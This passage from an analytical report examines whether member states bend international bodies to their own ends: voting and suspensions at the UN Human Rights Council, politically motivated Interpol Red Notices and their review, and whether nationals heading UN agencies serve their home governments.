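The published version of the study, *Preferences or blocs?* (2014), asks whether governments vote together because they belong to a bloc or because they want the same things. A statistical model from school testing places each government on a line according to its votes, then estimates how far its position depends on membership of the EU or the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and how far on its own record. Governments that tortured often voted differently from those that did not, and this held when Hug and Lukács switched to another measure of repression. The effect of belonging to a bloc was less reliable and disappeared in some versions of the model.

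A government's own record seems to affect its votes more than bloc discipline does. Contested elections could therefore change how the Council votes, even if every region kept its seats, by replacing some members with neighbours that have better records. However, the data cover only four years, and a model of this kind cannot show how a government would have voted without pressure from its allies.

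*Trojan horses* describes a further problem that elections cannot solve. A government can have a respectable record when it joins an organization and turn against the organization's purpose years later. The paper looks at members that had been democracies but whose democratic standards had fallen by at least a tenth since 1995, such as Hungary, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. These states were more likely than others to vote against resolutions that named a particular country.

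### Suspending a member

The UN General Assembly can suspend a Council member for gross and systematic violations of human rights by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. It suspended Libya in 2011 without a vote.

On 7 April 2022, after reports of killings by Russian troops in Bucha, near Kyiv, the Assembly suspended Russia from the Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Suspension required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 78 votes were enough. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have needed 117 votes and failed. Russia responded by giving up its seat, which it had won in 2020 on a closed slate with 158 votes.

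Burundi is a more ordinary case. *Trojan horses* counts seven resolutions on its abuses up to 2021, yet the Assembly re-elected it in 2026. The Assembly has so far suspended only governments that were already outcasts. The two-thirds majority needed to suspend any other member is hard to reach, since a government that will leave a state off a secret ballot may be unwilling to vote against it openly.

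### The American exits

According to Heritage Foundation (2020), George W. Bush's administration refused to run for a seat in 2006 because the new Council lacked the standards the administration had demanded. Barack Obama's administration reversed that policy and won a seat in 2009. The first Trump administration gave up its seat in June 2018, complaining of bias against Israel and of other members' human rights records. Under President Biden, the United States returned for one term, from 2022 to 2024.

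The United States then chose not to run again, which was unusual. Iceland, Spain and Switzerland had already announced that they would stand, and according to Dialogue Initiatives the Biden administration feared it would lose a contested race because of its support for Israel's war in Gaza. The United States therefore had no seat to give up when Trump ordered withdrawal from the Council in February 2025, but it stopped participating as an observer. In November 2025 it also stayed away from the Council's review of the American human rights record, which every UN member undergoes every few years.

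The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has long argued that the United States should leave the Council. Its *The U.S. Should Pursue an Alternative to the U.N. Human Rights Council* argued, after two years of American membership under Obama, that the Council had not improved much and that Washington should work through the UN General Assembly's human rights committee instead. A 2020 Heritage paper added that rejoining without reform would show other governments that they could have the legitimacy of American membership without making any changes.

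The later term partly supports Heritage's argument. The United States was on the Council in 2022 and still lost the vote on Xinjiang, and item 7 stayed on the agenda. But the Assembly's committee is a strange alternative, since it seats all 193 members, including every government that Washington objects to on the Council. The threat to withhold legitimacy has also achieved little. While the United States was absent, from mid-2018 until the end of 2021, the Assembly reformed neither the elections nor the agenda.

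The case for staying on the Council rests on close votes and the work of its investigators. The Xinjiang debate failed by two votes, so each seat and each government that can be persuaded matters. Inquiries into Iran, Ukraine and Syria collect testimony that courts can use later, and Voss-Kyeck told DW that the Council matters a great deal to civil society groups inside the countries concerned. Most of this work went on without the United States, and the Council opened an inquiry into Venezuela in 2019 during the American absence. This suggests that American membership is useful but not essential.

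A government would lose little by staying on the Council, because nothing the Council adopts binds its members. Staying also lets the government vote against item 7 resolutions, which observers cannot do. Membership would be riskier in a body that could order a government to halt a project or open its laboratories. If that body used the Council's voting rules, such an order could pass by 17 votes to 6 with 24 members abstaining.

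## Interpol: politically motivated Red Notices and disputed presidents

Unlike the Human Rights Council, Interpol can help a government put someone in prison. Interpol, which is based in Lyon and separate from the UN, passes requests between the police forces of its 196 member countries, and a request can lead to an arrest thousands of kilometres from the government that sent it. Critics say that authoritarian governments use these requests to pursue exiles. A government can do this without controlling Interpol's decisions, as long as its requests get past the people who check them.

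### How a request reaches a border

Each member country has a national central bureau, usually a unit of its own police. The human rights group Freedom for Eurasia points out that Britain's is called Interpol Manchester but belongs to the National Crime Agency. A bureau looking for someone abroad can ask Interpol's secretariat to publish a Red Notice, which goes to every member. It can also send a similar alert, called a diffusion, directly to some or all of the other bureaus.

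Interpol's *Red Notices* describes a notice as a request to "locate and provisionally arrest" a person pending extradition. A court or prosecutor in the requesting country must first have issued a warrant or similar order. Interpol cannot compel any police force to act, and each member decides what legal weight a notice has. Davies, a lawyer who has represented people named in such notices, writes in *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression* that some countries detain the person at once and others treat the notice only as an alert. Even without an arrest, the person may be unable to travel, and banks may close their accounts.

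Many people learn of a Red Notice against them only when an officer stops them. Interpol told the French investigative outlet Disclose that fewer than 10 per cent of the 86,000 Red Notices in circulation are public. Disclose reported the figure in *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes*, published in January 2026 as part of a joint investigation with the BBC based on thousands of leaked Interpol files.

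Article 3 of Interpol's constitution strictly forbids the organization from any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". Article 2 requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Other rules bar notices for adultery, homosexual acts and, in most cases, defamation. A government can easily get around these exclusions by accusing a critic of fraud. Interpol's staff then have to recognize the political motive behind an ordinary charge.

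### One request, from Moscow to deletion

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium producer whose metals went into military hardware, among other things. The state wanted to nationalize the company. In June 2022 the Russian authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds. He fled and later found refuge in France. Interpol's Moscow bureau then sent a diffusion asking for his arrest, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

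Pestrikov complained to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, the independent body that hears such cases. Seven months later, on 17 April 2024, he learned that Interpol had removed the alert. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years. The officers who reviewed the alert called the Russian information "formulaic" and found that the case had a "mostly political dimension".

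Interpol's check before publication failed in Pestrikov's case, but its review of the complaint worked. From March 2022, because of the invasion of Ukraine, Interpol's headquarters was supposed to approve every Russian notice and diffusion before it went out. Russia did not accuse Pestrikov until that June, so someone in Lyon either cleared the request or missed it. The complaint probably supplied context that the first reviewers lacked, but they could have seen that the Russian paperwork was thin.

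Diffusions carry a further risk because other bureaus receive them by email before Interpol has finished its review, with a warning that they are not yet authorized, according to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*. A police force that ignores the warning can arrest someone before the review ends. In December 2021, before the special checks on Russia began, Italian police detained the Ukrainian opera director Eugene Lavrenchuk in Naples on a Russian diffusion alleging fraud. It is not clear whether they acted before or after Interpol had reviewed it. He spent 35 days in jail and another two months under house arrest. Interpol eventually judged the case political and removed his name.

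Even after Interpol deletes a Red Notice, the requesting country can keep the person on its own wanted list and ask other governments for an arrest through channels that Interpol does not control.

### The two filters

Interpol created its Notices and Diffusions Task Force in 2016. The unit's lawyers and police officers review requests before publication, using software and political information to pick out the doubtful ones. They may check, for example, whether another country has given the person refugee status or refused to extradite them. The unit has 45 staff, according to Red Notice Monitor, a website that tracks abuse of the system. Interpol issued a record 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, or about 345 for each member of the unit, not counting diffusions or the old notices that the unit also rechecks.

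In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, 54 per cent more than in 2023. About one in eight of these decisions rested on human rights (111, under Article 2) or politics (194, under Article 3), according to Nyman Gibson Miralis, an Australian law firm that relays Interpol's figures. The other 2,157 were made for reasons such as missing criteria or an uncooperative bureau.

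In a reply that Euronews (2023) published, Interpol defended itself by pointing out that there were 483 refusals in 2021, against 23,716 alerts issued, or about 2 per cent. But a low refusal rate could mean either that abuse is rare or that reviewers miss most of it, and a rising rate could mean more abuse or better checks.

Interpol's General Assembly elects the seven members of the complaints commission. The commission considered five requests from individuals in 1986, according to Red Notice Law Journal (2026), and accepted 2,586 in 2024. It closed 2,717 cases that year and found that about 60 per cent of the data people asked it to delete broke Interpol's rules, according to *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (McHenry and Kamara, 2025).

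The 60 per cent figure for contested notices includes cases in which the national bureau failed to answer the commission's questions, so it does not mean that 60 per cent were political. The commission's members found 65 per cent of the data compliant in the harder cases, which they discuss in session. These totals cover only people who found out about their notice and applied. Disclose counted at least 322 people who won deletion in 2024.

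The commission is supposed to rule on deletion within nine months, but McHenry said that delays were significant and would probably get worse in 2025. A bigger problem is that the commission can only consider whether the data comply with Interpol's rules. It cannot decide whether evidence is false or a country's courts are unfair, as exiles often allege.

An independent commission can also remove Red Notices that should stand. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* alleges that a corrupt network centred on a former chairperson of the commission and Moldova's Interpol bureau had Red Notices removed for at least 28 alleged criminals. Members may also have ties to the governments whose requests they judge. In December 2026 the assembly elected Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, to the commission by 83 of 131 votes, according to DT Next's *India's Padmini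 Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*. Her employer is also India's Interpol bureau, so complaints about Indian notices would give her a conflict of interest unless she stood aside.

### Which governments misuse the system

Russia had 4,817 Red Notices and 5,240 diffusions in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country. That year the complaints commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia and found that nearly half breached Interpol's rules. Those files amount to about 1 per cent of Russia's alerts, but most people named in them never complained, so the true share of abusive alerts could be much higher.

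Tajikistan, with about ten million people, ranked third with nearly 3,500 Red Notices. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) reports that the Tajik government has used terrorism charges to pursue political opponents and Muslims with no link to armed groups. China ranked seventh and Turkey ninth. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that China has used Interpol against critics, members of persecuted religious minorities and businesspeople with political connections.

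Democracies occasionally do the same. In 2012 Japan obtained a Red Notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson. Interpol deleted it only in 2025, after he had spent five months in prison in Greenland, and acknowledged "the political elements" of the case.

Independent counts are much smaller than Interpol's own. Freedom House documented 11 politically motivated uses of Interpol in 2025, including requests linked to Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan, according to Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026). Outside researchers can count only cases that become public, so this figure is a poor guide to the total.

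### Limits on Russia and other offenders

Interpol can place a bureau that keeps breaking the rules under "corrective measures". The secretariat may check all of the bureau's requests or suspend its right to send them, but a suspension longer than three months needs approval from the Executive Committee, a 13-member board that the assembly elects. The constitution has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain, the United States and other governments wanted Interpol to cut Moscow off from its systems. Interpol instead announced on 10 March that it would check Russia's requests, and three months later it extended the checks to Russian police emails.

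Interpol's checks stopped some requests, including fourteen that staff blocked between January and April 2024. Seven of these targeted judges of the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The court had issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023.

Interpol's controls worked less well on direct messages between police forces. Even strict controls in Lyon cannot easily prevent a police force that is friendly to the requesting country from answering a request. In February 2023 Moscow asked Armenia and Germany for records on Armen Aramyan, without saying that he was an exiled journalist. It also obtained details from Turkey about Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service. In January 2025 the Interpol department in charge of corrective measures still complained of "flagrant violations".

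Russia was one of six countries under Interpol's corrective measures in April 2025. Disclose says in one article that Interpol has since eased the checks on Moscow, and in another that it lifted the measures altogether. Interpol did not answer Disclose's questions on the subject.

Interpol rarely reveals which countries it has disciplined, or why. Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026) criticize this secrecy in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*. They note that Interpol publicly confirmed its measures against Russia and Syria, whose wars had already drawn international condemnation. But in July 2025 an Interpol official, without naming the country, described a bureau whose requests had broken the rules 30 to 40 per cent of the time, many of them aimed at activists and critics. The official said supervision had cut the rate to zero within two years. If that is accurate,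 the measures can work, and secrecy may make it easier for an offending government to cooperate. But secrecy also prevents courts and asylum officials from treating that government's notices with suspicion.

It is also hard to tell whether Interpol gives equal treatment to countries that break its rules in similar ways. According to a confidential memo from January 2025, Turkish requests broke the rules more often than those of most countries, yet Disclose found no corrective measures against Turkey, and ICIJ found none against China. This is the best evidence of bias in the secretariat's work, although some of the decisions that would explain it are secret.

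In December 2021, Congress included provisions of the Transnational Repression Accountability and Prevention (TRAP) Act in the annual defence bill. They forbid American agencies to extradite anyone solely on the basis of a Red Notice or diffusion, and direct the government to push for reform inside Interpol and report to Congress on abuse by other members. The extradition rule changed little, since extradition from the United States already required more than a notice. It also does not protect anyone whom police stop in a third country.

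Interpol's assembly amended its data rules and the statute of the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF) in November 2025, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). The next assembly, held in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026, revised the quality standards for national bureaus, according to the Hong Kong government's *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* (2026). Neither that account nor Infobae's *Interpol aprueba en Hong Kong un marco unificado para acelerar la captura* (2026) mentions a new measure against politically motivated notices.

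The delegates did make the system more powerful. They approved a plan to connect national border and police databases to Interpol's, so that officers at airports, ports and land crossings can check people in real time. This will help catch fugitives, but it will also make a political notice harder to escape. They also voted 114 to 0, with three abstentions, to make the Silver Notice permanent. This notice asks members to trace a suspect's money and property. *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Leung, 2026) reports that Ben Keith, a lawyer who challenges Red Notices, welcomed it as a police tool but warned that autocratic governments could use it to track dissidents.

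The assembly also voted 106 to one for a resolution against the use of AI in crime and terrorism, according to The Standard's *Interpol warns AI fuels scams and terror as members back misuse resolution* (2026). The resolution calls for police forces to share information and work with AI companies against criminals, so it was much easier for rival governments to support than Russia's UN draft on AI had been nine days earlier.

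### The disputed presidents

Meng Hongwei, a deputy minister of public security in China, became Interpol's first Chinese president in 2016. Human rights groups feared that he would use the post to serve Beijing. Halfway through his four-year term he disappeared on a trip home, and it later emerged that the authorities had detained him and accused him of bribery (TRT World, *Interpol names UAE official as president*). A Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison in 2020. China lost the presidency by arresting him, which is hard to reconcile with a careful plan to control Interpol. The arrest also showed that his international office did not protect him from his home government.

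In November 2018 the assembly chose Kim Jong-yang of South Korea to finish the term. He defeated Alexander Prokopchuk, a Russian police general who had run Moscow's Interpol bureau. Critics blamed Prokopchuk for the bureau's notices against the Kremlin's opponents, and Ukraine and Lithuania had warned that they might leave Interpol if he won.

Interpol's General Assembly elected Ahmed Naser al-Raisi of the United Arab Emirates president in 2021, with 68.9 per cent of the votes in the third round. Human rights groups accused him of involvement in torture and arbitrary detention as inspector general of the Emirati interior ministry. He already faced criminal complaints in five countries, including Britain, France and Turkey, according to UDN's *中國再度入選國際刑警組織執委會 2026年大會香港舉行*. After his election he called police abuse "abhorrent and intolerable", and he served his full term.

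When al-Raisi's term ended in November 2025, the French police official Lucas Philippe won the presidency with 84 of 164 votes. Turkey's Mustafa Serkan Sabanca won 60, according to Le7tv's *France's Lucas Philippe Elected in Marrakech New Interpol President* (2025), and candidates from Namibia and Ethiopia shared the other 20. If two of Philippe's supporters had voted for someone else, he would not have had a majority. Red Notice Monitor (2025) wrote that a Turkish victory would have been "a disaster for INTERPOL".

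The president has less power than these contests suggest. According to INTERPOL's *Role of the President*, the post is part-time and unpaid, and the president keeps a job in the national police or ministry. The president chairs the assembly and the Executive Committee, while the secretary-general, a full-time official, runs the organization from day to day, including the staff who approve and refuse notices. A president would have no formal authority to protect a particular Red Notice.

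The Executive Committee matters more because, besides approving long suspensions, it chooses the single candidate for secretary-general whom the assembly then accepts or rejects. In 2024, with al-Raisi in the chair, it chose Valdecy Urquiza of Brazil over Stephen Kavanagh, a senior British official at Interpol who had campaigned on preventing the abuse of Red Notices. No evidence has emerged that Kavanagh's campaign was the reason, and Urquiza was a credible choice.

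Some members of the committee have a direct interest in its decisions. Wang Yong was head of China's national bureau when the assembly elected him to the committee in 2024, and he became vice-president for Asia in 2025. Members like him can help decide whether to suspend other countries' bureaus, and perhaps their own. A few such seats would do more than the presidency to protect a government that abuses the system.

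### Why its critics stay

Governments that distrust Interpol keep using it because their police need its databases. These hold 156 million records on wanted people, stolen passports, fingerprints and more, and national police searched them 9 billion times in 2025, according to The Standard's *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026). Interpol helped catch Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb leaders convicted over the Srebrenica genocide. In a six-month operation in 2025, police from 17 countries arrested 85 people wanted under Red Notices, according to INTERPOL's *International fugitive hunt leads to 85 arrests* (2025).

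A government gives up little by staying in Interpol, because it can ignore any Red Notice on its own territory. Leaving would not protect its citizens or the exiles it shelters when they travel, since other countries would still receive Russian and Chinese requests. The government would also lose its vote on the assembly's rules and elections.

About a dozen Western governments have suspended extradition or legal-assistance treaties with Hong Kong since China imposed a national security law there in 2020. Many still sent police to the 2026 assembly in the city, including the United States, which had spent the year leaving other international organizations. At the assembly, China offered to train 10,000 officers from developing countries, and Urquiza called China a strategic partner, according to The Standard's *Cross-border cooperation in focus as Interpol kicks off in Hong Kong* (2026).

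Their attendance is good evidence that Interpol is useful but weak evidence that it is neutral. China keeps Taiwan out, so Taiwan has no access to the databases, even though its police might be useful to other countries. Yet Article 3, the ban on political matters, also protects the governments that complain about how Interpol enforces it. In August 2026 Turkey asked for a Red Notice against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the interception of an aid convoy bound for Gaza. British officials have reportedly asked Interpol to treat any Argentine requests over an oil project in the Falkland Islands as political, according to Peters & Peters' *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*. Britain needs Article 3 to defeat such requests, and it can invoke the article more easily as a member.

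## Nationals of rival states at the head of UN agencies: do staff serve their governments?

Interpol's president has little say over individual notices. The head of a UN agency usually has more power, because the head appoints most of the staff, proposes the budget and supervises drafts that governments later vote on. A government that wants to steer an agency might therefore try to get one of its nationals into the top post. Its success depends on whether officials keep serving their home country once in office, and a dispute over that question caused a crisis at the UN in 1960 and 1961.

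### Khrushchev's three secretaries

In July 1960 the Security Council authorized military help for the government of the Congo, which had just won independence from Belgium. The Swedish Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, ran the operation, and the Soviet government concluded that he was running it for the West. That September, Khrushchev (1960), in *Speech by Mr. Khrushchev, Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. Under this plan, which became known as the troika, each would have a veto, according to Papers Past's *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*.

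The proposal rested on the claim, which Khrushchev made to the American columnist Walter Lippmann, that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". According to a Soviet-side record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the reasoning was that America would never accept a Secretary-General who acted for the socialist countries, so they had no reason to accept one who, in their view, carried out America's will. With three secretaries, nobody could use the office against any of the three groups.

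Moscow pressed the idea hard. In February 1961, after the murder of Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first prime minister, Khrushchev gave instructions for a letter to Asian and African governments about reorganizing the UN, in which he blamed Hammarskjöld for failing to prevent the killing (*Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, 1961). That summer he told President Kennedy in Vienna that the plan was "not negotiable". Time's *Russia The Three Horses* reports that Soviet delegates were by then demanding the same formula at every international conference, including the talks on a nuclear test ban.

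The Soviet complaint had some basis. Americans held between a fifth and a quarter of the UN's senior posts in the 1950s, partly because it was hard to recruit people from other continents to New York. But the troika was a poor remedy. The Soviet Union could already veto a mission in the Security Council, as it could have done with the Congo operation. The troika would have added a second veto over how officials carried out approved missions, so any bloc could have halted one halfway through. Few neutral states supported the troika, although it offered them a third of the power.

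In July 1961 Hammarskjöld formally rejected the plan to divide all posts among the three blocs. He also turned down a milder proposal from neutral states to appoint three deputies, one from each bloc, according to Papers Past's *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration*. He died in a plane crash in September. The Soviet Union then accepted a single successor but wanted to require him to consult three assistants on every issue, while the United States proposed five assistants whom he would not have to consult. *Time* called compulsory consultation "a vestigial veto". The post went to U Thant of Burma, who had attacked the troika as a device to weaken the UN, according to the United Nations' *U Thant*.

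The Soviet Union put more effective pressure on the UN by withholding money. It refused to pay its share of the Congo operation, as did France, which had quarrelled with Hammarskjöld separately. The operation cost $120 million in 1961, well above the Secretariat's budget of under $70 million the year before. The two governments caused a financial crisis at the UN without needing officials of their own in New York.

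### Hammarskjöld's reply at Oxford

In his Oxford lecture of 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) answered Khrushchev's claim. He began with the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations. An early plan for the League called for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns serving its council. Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, instead built a single staff whose members answered only to the League. The troika would therefore have brought back an arrangement similar to one that governments had abandoned forty years earlier.

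The UN's founders rejected several proposals to give governments more control over staff. One would have required a government's consent before the UN could hire its nationals. Most members thought this would let governments put pressure on the Secretary-General. Another would have had members choose the deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents argued that such deputies would answer to the states that elected them and weaken the Secretary-General's responsibility for the whole organization.

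Hammarskjöld then distinguished two meanings of neutrality. The League's officials stayed neutral by avoiding political decisions, and Drummond never addressed its Assembly. The UN's Secretary-General cannot do this, because the Charter lets governments give him political tasks. Hammarskjöld's instructions for the Congo, a single paragraph, were to consult the country's government, which soon split into rival factions supported by different UN members. Any choice between them would have offended someone. Hammarskjöld argued that an official in that position remains neutral if national interests and ideologies do not influence the choice.

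Two weeks later, at a press conference, Hammarskjöld conceded that there may be no neutral man, since anyone worth anything has ideals, but he insisted that a person of integrity can still take "neutral action". He accepted Khrushchev's premise but denied that it justified the troika. Governments can still check an official's decisions for bias.

The reply relies heavily on integrity, which outsiders cannot observe, and Hammarskjöld had a personal stake because he was defending his own conduct. But some of his evidence supported a stricter rule. He quoted the UN's preparatory commission of 1945, which doubted that officials on loan from national administrations could put the international interest first while they were "dependent upon them for their future". He accepted some secondment but thought the system would come under serious strain if more than about a third of the staff were on short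 loans from governments.

The United States, like communist governments, tested Article 100, the Charter's ban on staff taking instructions from governments. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities investigated the loyalty of American staff at the UN, often relying on inference. The UN agreed to consider information from Washington but refused to dismiss people on suspicion alone or on evidence it could not see, reasoning that this would amount to taking instructions. According to Hammarskjöld, the United States eventually accepted this principle in its procedures.

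Khrushchev's claim was probably truer of Soviet officials than of any others. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee claimed that the 800 Soviet citizens on the UN's staff reported directly to Soviet missions and that about a quarter of them were intelligence officers. The committee had an obvious interest in saying so. But the Soviet government openly preferred to lend officials to the UN for short periods rather than let them make permanent careers there, which kept them dependent on Moscow and gave them little chance to become independent even if they wanted to.

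### Four agencies under Chinese nationals

By 2020, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's fifteen specialized agencies, and no other country had more than one. Qu Dongyu led the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Houlin Zhao the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Fang Liu the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and Li Yong the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). American officials saw this as a plan to gradually capture the agencies by filling their top posts.

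The FAO election of June 2019 gave critics their best evidence of a determined Chinese campaign. Qu Dongyu, then a Chinese deputy minister of agriculture, won 108 of 191 votes in the first round. The French candidate won 71 and Georgia's, whom Washington favoured, won 12. Press reports suggested that China had offered money and trade in return for support, and noted that it had forgiven part of Cameroon's debt shortly before Cameroon's candidate withdrew. The ballot was secret, so nobody can show that these favours changed votes. Western disunity did not decide the result, because the French and Georgian candidates won only 83 votes between them.

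Zhao's rise at the ITU looks different. He had spent about sixteen years in senior posts there, eight of them as deputy, before members first elected him to lead it (ITU, 2014). He was re-elected unopposed with 176 votes from the 178 states present (ITU, 2018), so nearly every Western government in the room must have supported him. If those governments saw a Chinese head as a danger to the ITU, they had not yet acted on that concern.

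The most damaging evidence that UN officials serve their governments while in office comes from Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017. In a 2018 interview on Chinese state television, he described ordering the removal of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a UN forum on indigenous peoples. He said that even as a UN official he would defend China's interests where its sovereignty and security were at stake.

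Wu described using a UN post against a critic of his government, which is close to the kind of proof that the objection about staff requires. Yet his account did not depend on an order from Beijing. An official who already shares his government's view of a dispute needs no instructions, so Article 100 is hard to apply to him. A rule that kept Wu from deciding any matter about China would have been stronger in his case.

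Other complaints are harder to trace to the person in charge. ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its assembly in 2016, when Fang Liu was its secretary-general. Juan Carlos Salazar, a Colombian, replaced her in 2021, and Taiwan is still excluded. As at the WHO, China's influence over the member states explains this better than one official's loyalty.

In 2019 leaked documents showed that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. Critics worried because developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a company that writes a standard gains an advantage in those markets. The standards might also treat storing faces and tracking people as normal features of a city's cameras.

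The proposals don't show that Zhao served Beijing. Companies can join the ITU and submit proposals whatever the nationality of its head, and member states can object before a standard is approved. Chaesub Lee, a South Korean, ran the standards bureau at the time. The Chinese companies gained influence mainly by sending many engineers and drafts. A Western government worried about that influence would do better to send its own engineers than to fight over the post of secretary-general.

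### The American campaigns at WIPO and the ITU

In 2020 the United States opposed China's nominee to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Wang Binying, who was already a deputy director general there. WIPO receives patent applications from around the world before they are public, and American officials argued that China, which they accused of stealing technology, should not have one of its nationals in charge of them. They campaigned for Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office. On 4 March WIPO's 83-state Coordination Committee chose Tang over Wang by 55 votes to 28.

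The result counts against the idea that China could win the leadership of any agency it wanted. A campaign by one rival government helped defeat a qualified insider, though some members probably preferred Tang for other reasons. Wang then stayed on as one of Tang's deputies until 2026. The American case against her in 2020 was also about what she might do, since her opponents pointed to China's record on technology theft but cited no decision of hers that had favoured Beijing.

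At the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States defeated Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy telecommunications minister, by 139 votes to 25 in September 2022, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. The International Business Times' *Doreen Bogdan-Martin will become the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union* reports that she succeeded Zhao, whose second and last term was ending. Russia had enough support to defeat a proposal to bar Russian candidates, but little for Ismailov himself. The two votes are compatible because a government can defend a country's right to compete without wanting it to win.

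On 12 November 2026 Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). She had no opponent. The US government had formally nominated her, as ITU's *Candidatura al cargo de Secretaria General* records. This is the normal procedure, and Qu's and Ismailov's candidacies also began with a letter from a government. The nomination does not show whether she takes instructions from Washington.

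Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, welcomed the ITU election results as a victory for "an open, free Internet" that left democratic nations in control. But one of the ITU's five elected leaders, Adel Darwish, comes from Bahrain, a monarchy that Freedom House rates Not Free. Alexander is a former American official who managed the end of US oversight of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. Her view assumes, as American critics of Chinese officials do, that agency heads will favour their own country's politics. If nationality predicts conduct, Beijing has as much reason to distrust an American at the ITU as Washington had to distrust Zhao.

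The ITU's members elect the secretary-general, the deputy and the directors of three bureaus separately, a protection against capture that most agencies lack. The founders of the UN rejected elected deputies because they would answer to the voters and not to the chief. At the ITU, that independence makes it harder for one person to control all of the work. It also means the head can promise less, since colleagues with their own mandates may disagree.

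### Who holds the posts in 2026

Chinese nationals headed four UN agencies in 2020. Of those four, only the FAO still has a Chinese head, Qu, whose second and last term ends in 2027. Gerd Müller, a German, succeeded Li Yong at UNIDO. The newest appointments at the ITU and WIPO spread the senior posts widely.

| Organization | Post | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| ITU, elected November 2026 | Secretary-general | United States |
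| | Deputy secretary-general | Bahrain |
| | Directors for radio, standards and development | France, Japan, Estonia |
| WIPO, team from October 2026 | Director general | Singapore |
| | Four deputy directors general | China, France, South Africa, United States |
| | Four assistant directors general | Colombia, Japan, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

China has one of these fourteen posts and Russia none. The United States, France and Japan have two each. China's share is low given the size of its economy and dues, but the table leaves out the boards on which China remains strong. It kept its seat on the ITU's 48-member Council, while members did not elect Russia. China's candidate, Cheng Jianjun, also won another term on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which settles disputes between states over radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

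Xinhua reports that Cheng is due to chair the board in 2027 and presents his election as recognition of the "impartial stance" of Chinese experts. Cheng also has a professional tie to China as a director of its National Data Group. Under the ITU's constitution, board members must act as custodians of an international public trust and must not intervene in decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. This recusal rule would have covered Wu's conduct, but it doesn't stop a member from favouring an ally or lobbying colleagues in private.

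WIPO's appointments provoked a more open argument. WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026) records a debate in July on Tang's choice of eight deputy and assistant directors general from 44 applicants. India complained that none came from the Asia and Pacific Group, which has 46 members with some three billion people and, at WIPO, does not include Japan or China. Russia objected that more than half came from a single group, which must be the Western and other rich states, since their nationals hold five of the eight posts. China supported the whole list and called the selection the director general's prerogative, although Tang had beaten its candidate for the job.

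Brazil complained that WIPO treats certain nationalities as "captive owners" of senior posts, which pass between people from the same country. The American and French deputies do replace an American and a Frenchwoman, and the Chinese deputy replaces Wang. But Brazil also wanted Tang to give priority to candidates whom governments had formally backed. That would strengthen the practice it complained about, since officials who owe their jobs to a government's support have more reason to favor that government. It also comes close to the government approval of staff that UN members rejected in 1945.

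Argentina's criticism was the most useful for anyone trying to check for bias. Its delegate said that the papers described the selection process but did not explain why Tang had chosen these eight people. Russia added that the secretariat had promised informal consultations but had not held them. Neither country accused any of the eight of serving a government. Brazil had reservations but did not block the list.

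Tang's division of the work may also limit suspicion. Laura Peter, a former deputy head of the US patent office, runs the patents and technology sector, as another American did before her. Shen Changyu of China runs brands and designs. An American therefore oversees the most sensitive applications, which reassures Washington but gives other governments the same reason to worry that American officials had in 2020. That worry would have to rest on something Peter or her staff had done, and no delegate named anything.

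The great powers also divide posts informally elsewhere in the UN. France has traditionally supplied the head of peacekeeping, the United States the head of political affairs, Russia the head of counter-terrorism and the United Kingdom the head of humanitarian affairs, according to the Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Chinese diplomats, including Wu, have led economic and social affairs since 2007. Khrushchev's idea that senior posts belong to blocs therefore survives in a weaker form, without the veto. Long control of one department may matter more than an agency headship, because a government can influence several heads in a row and no successor is likely to question how the previous ones did the work.

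### What studies of nationality can measure

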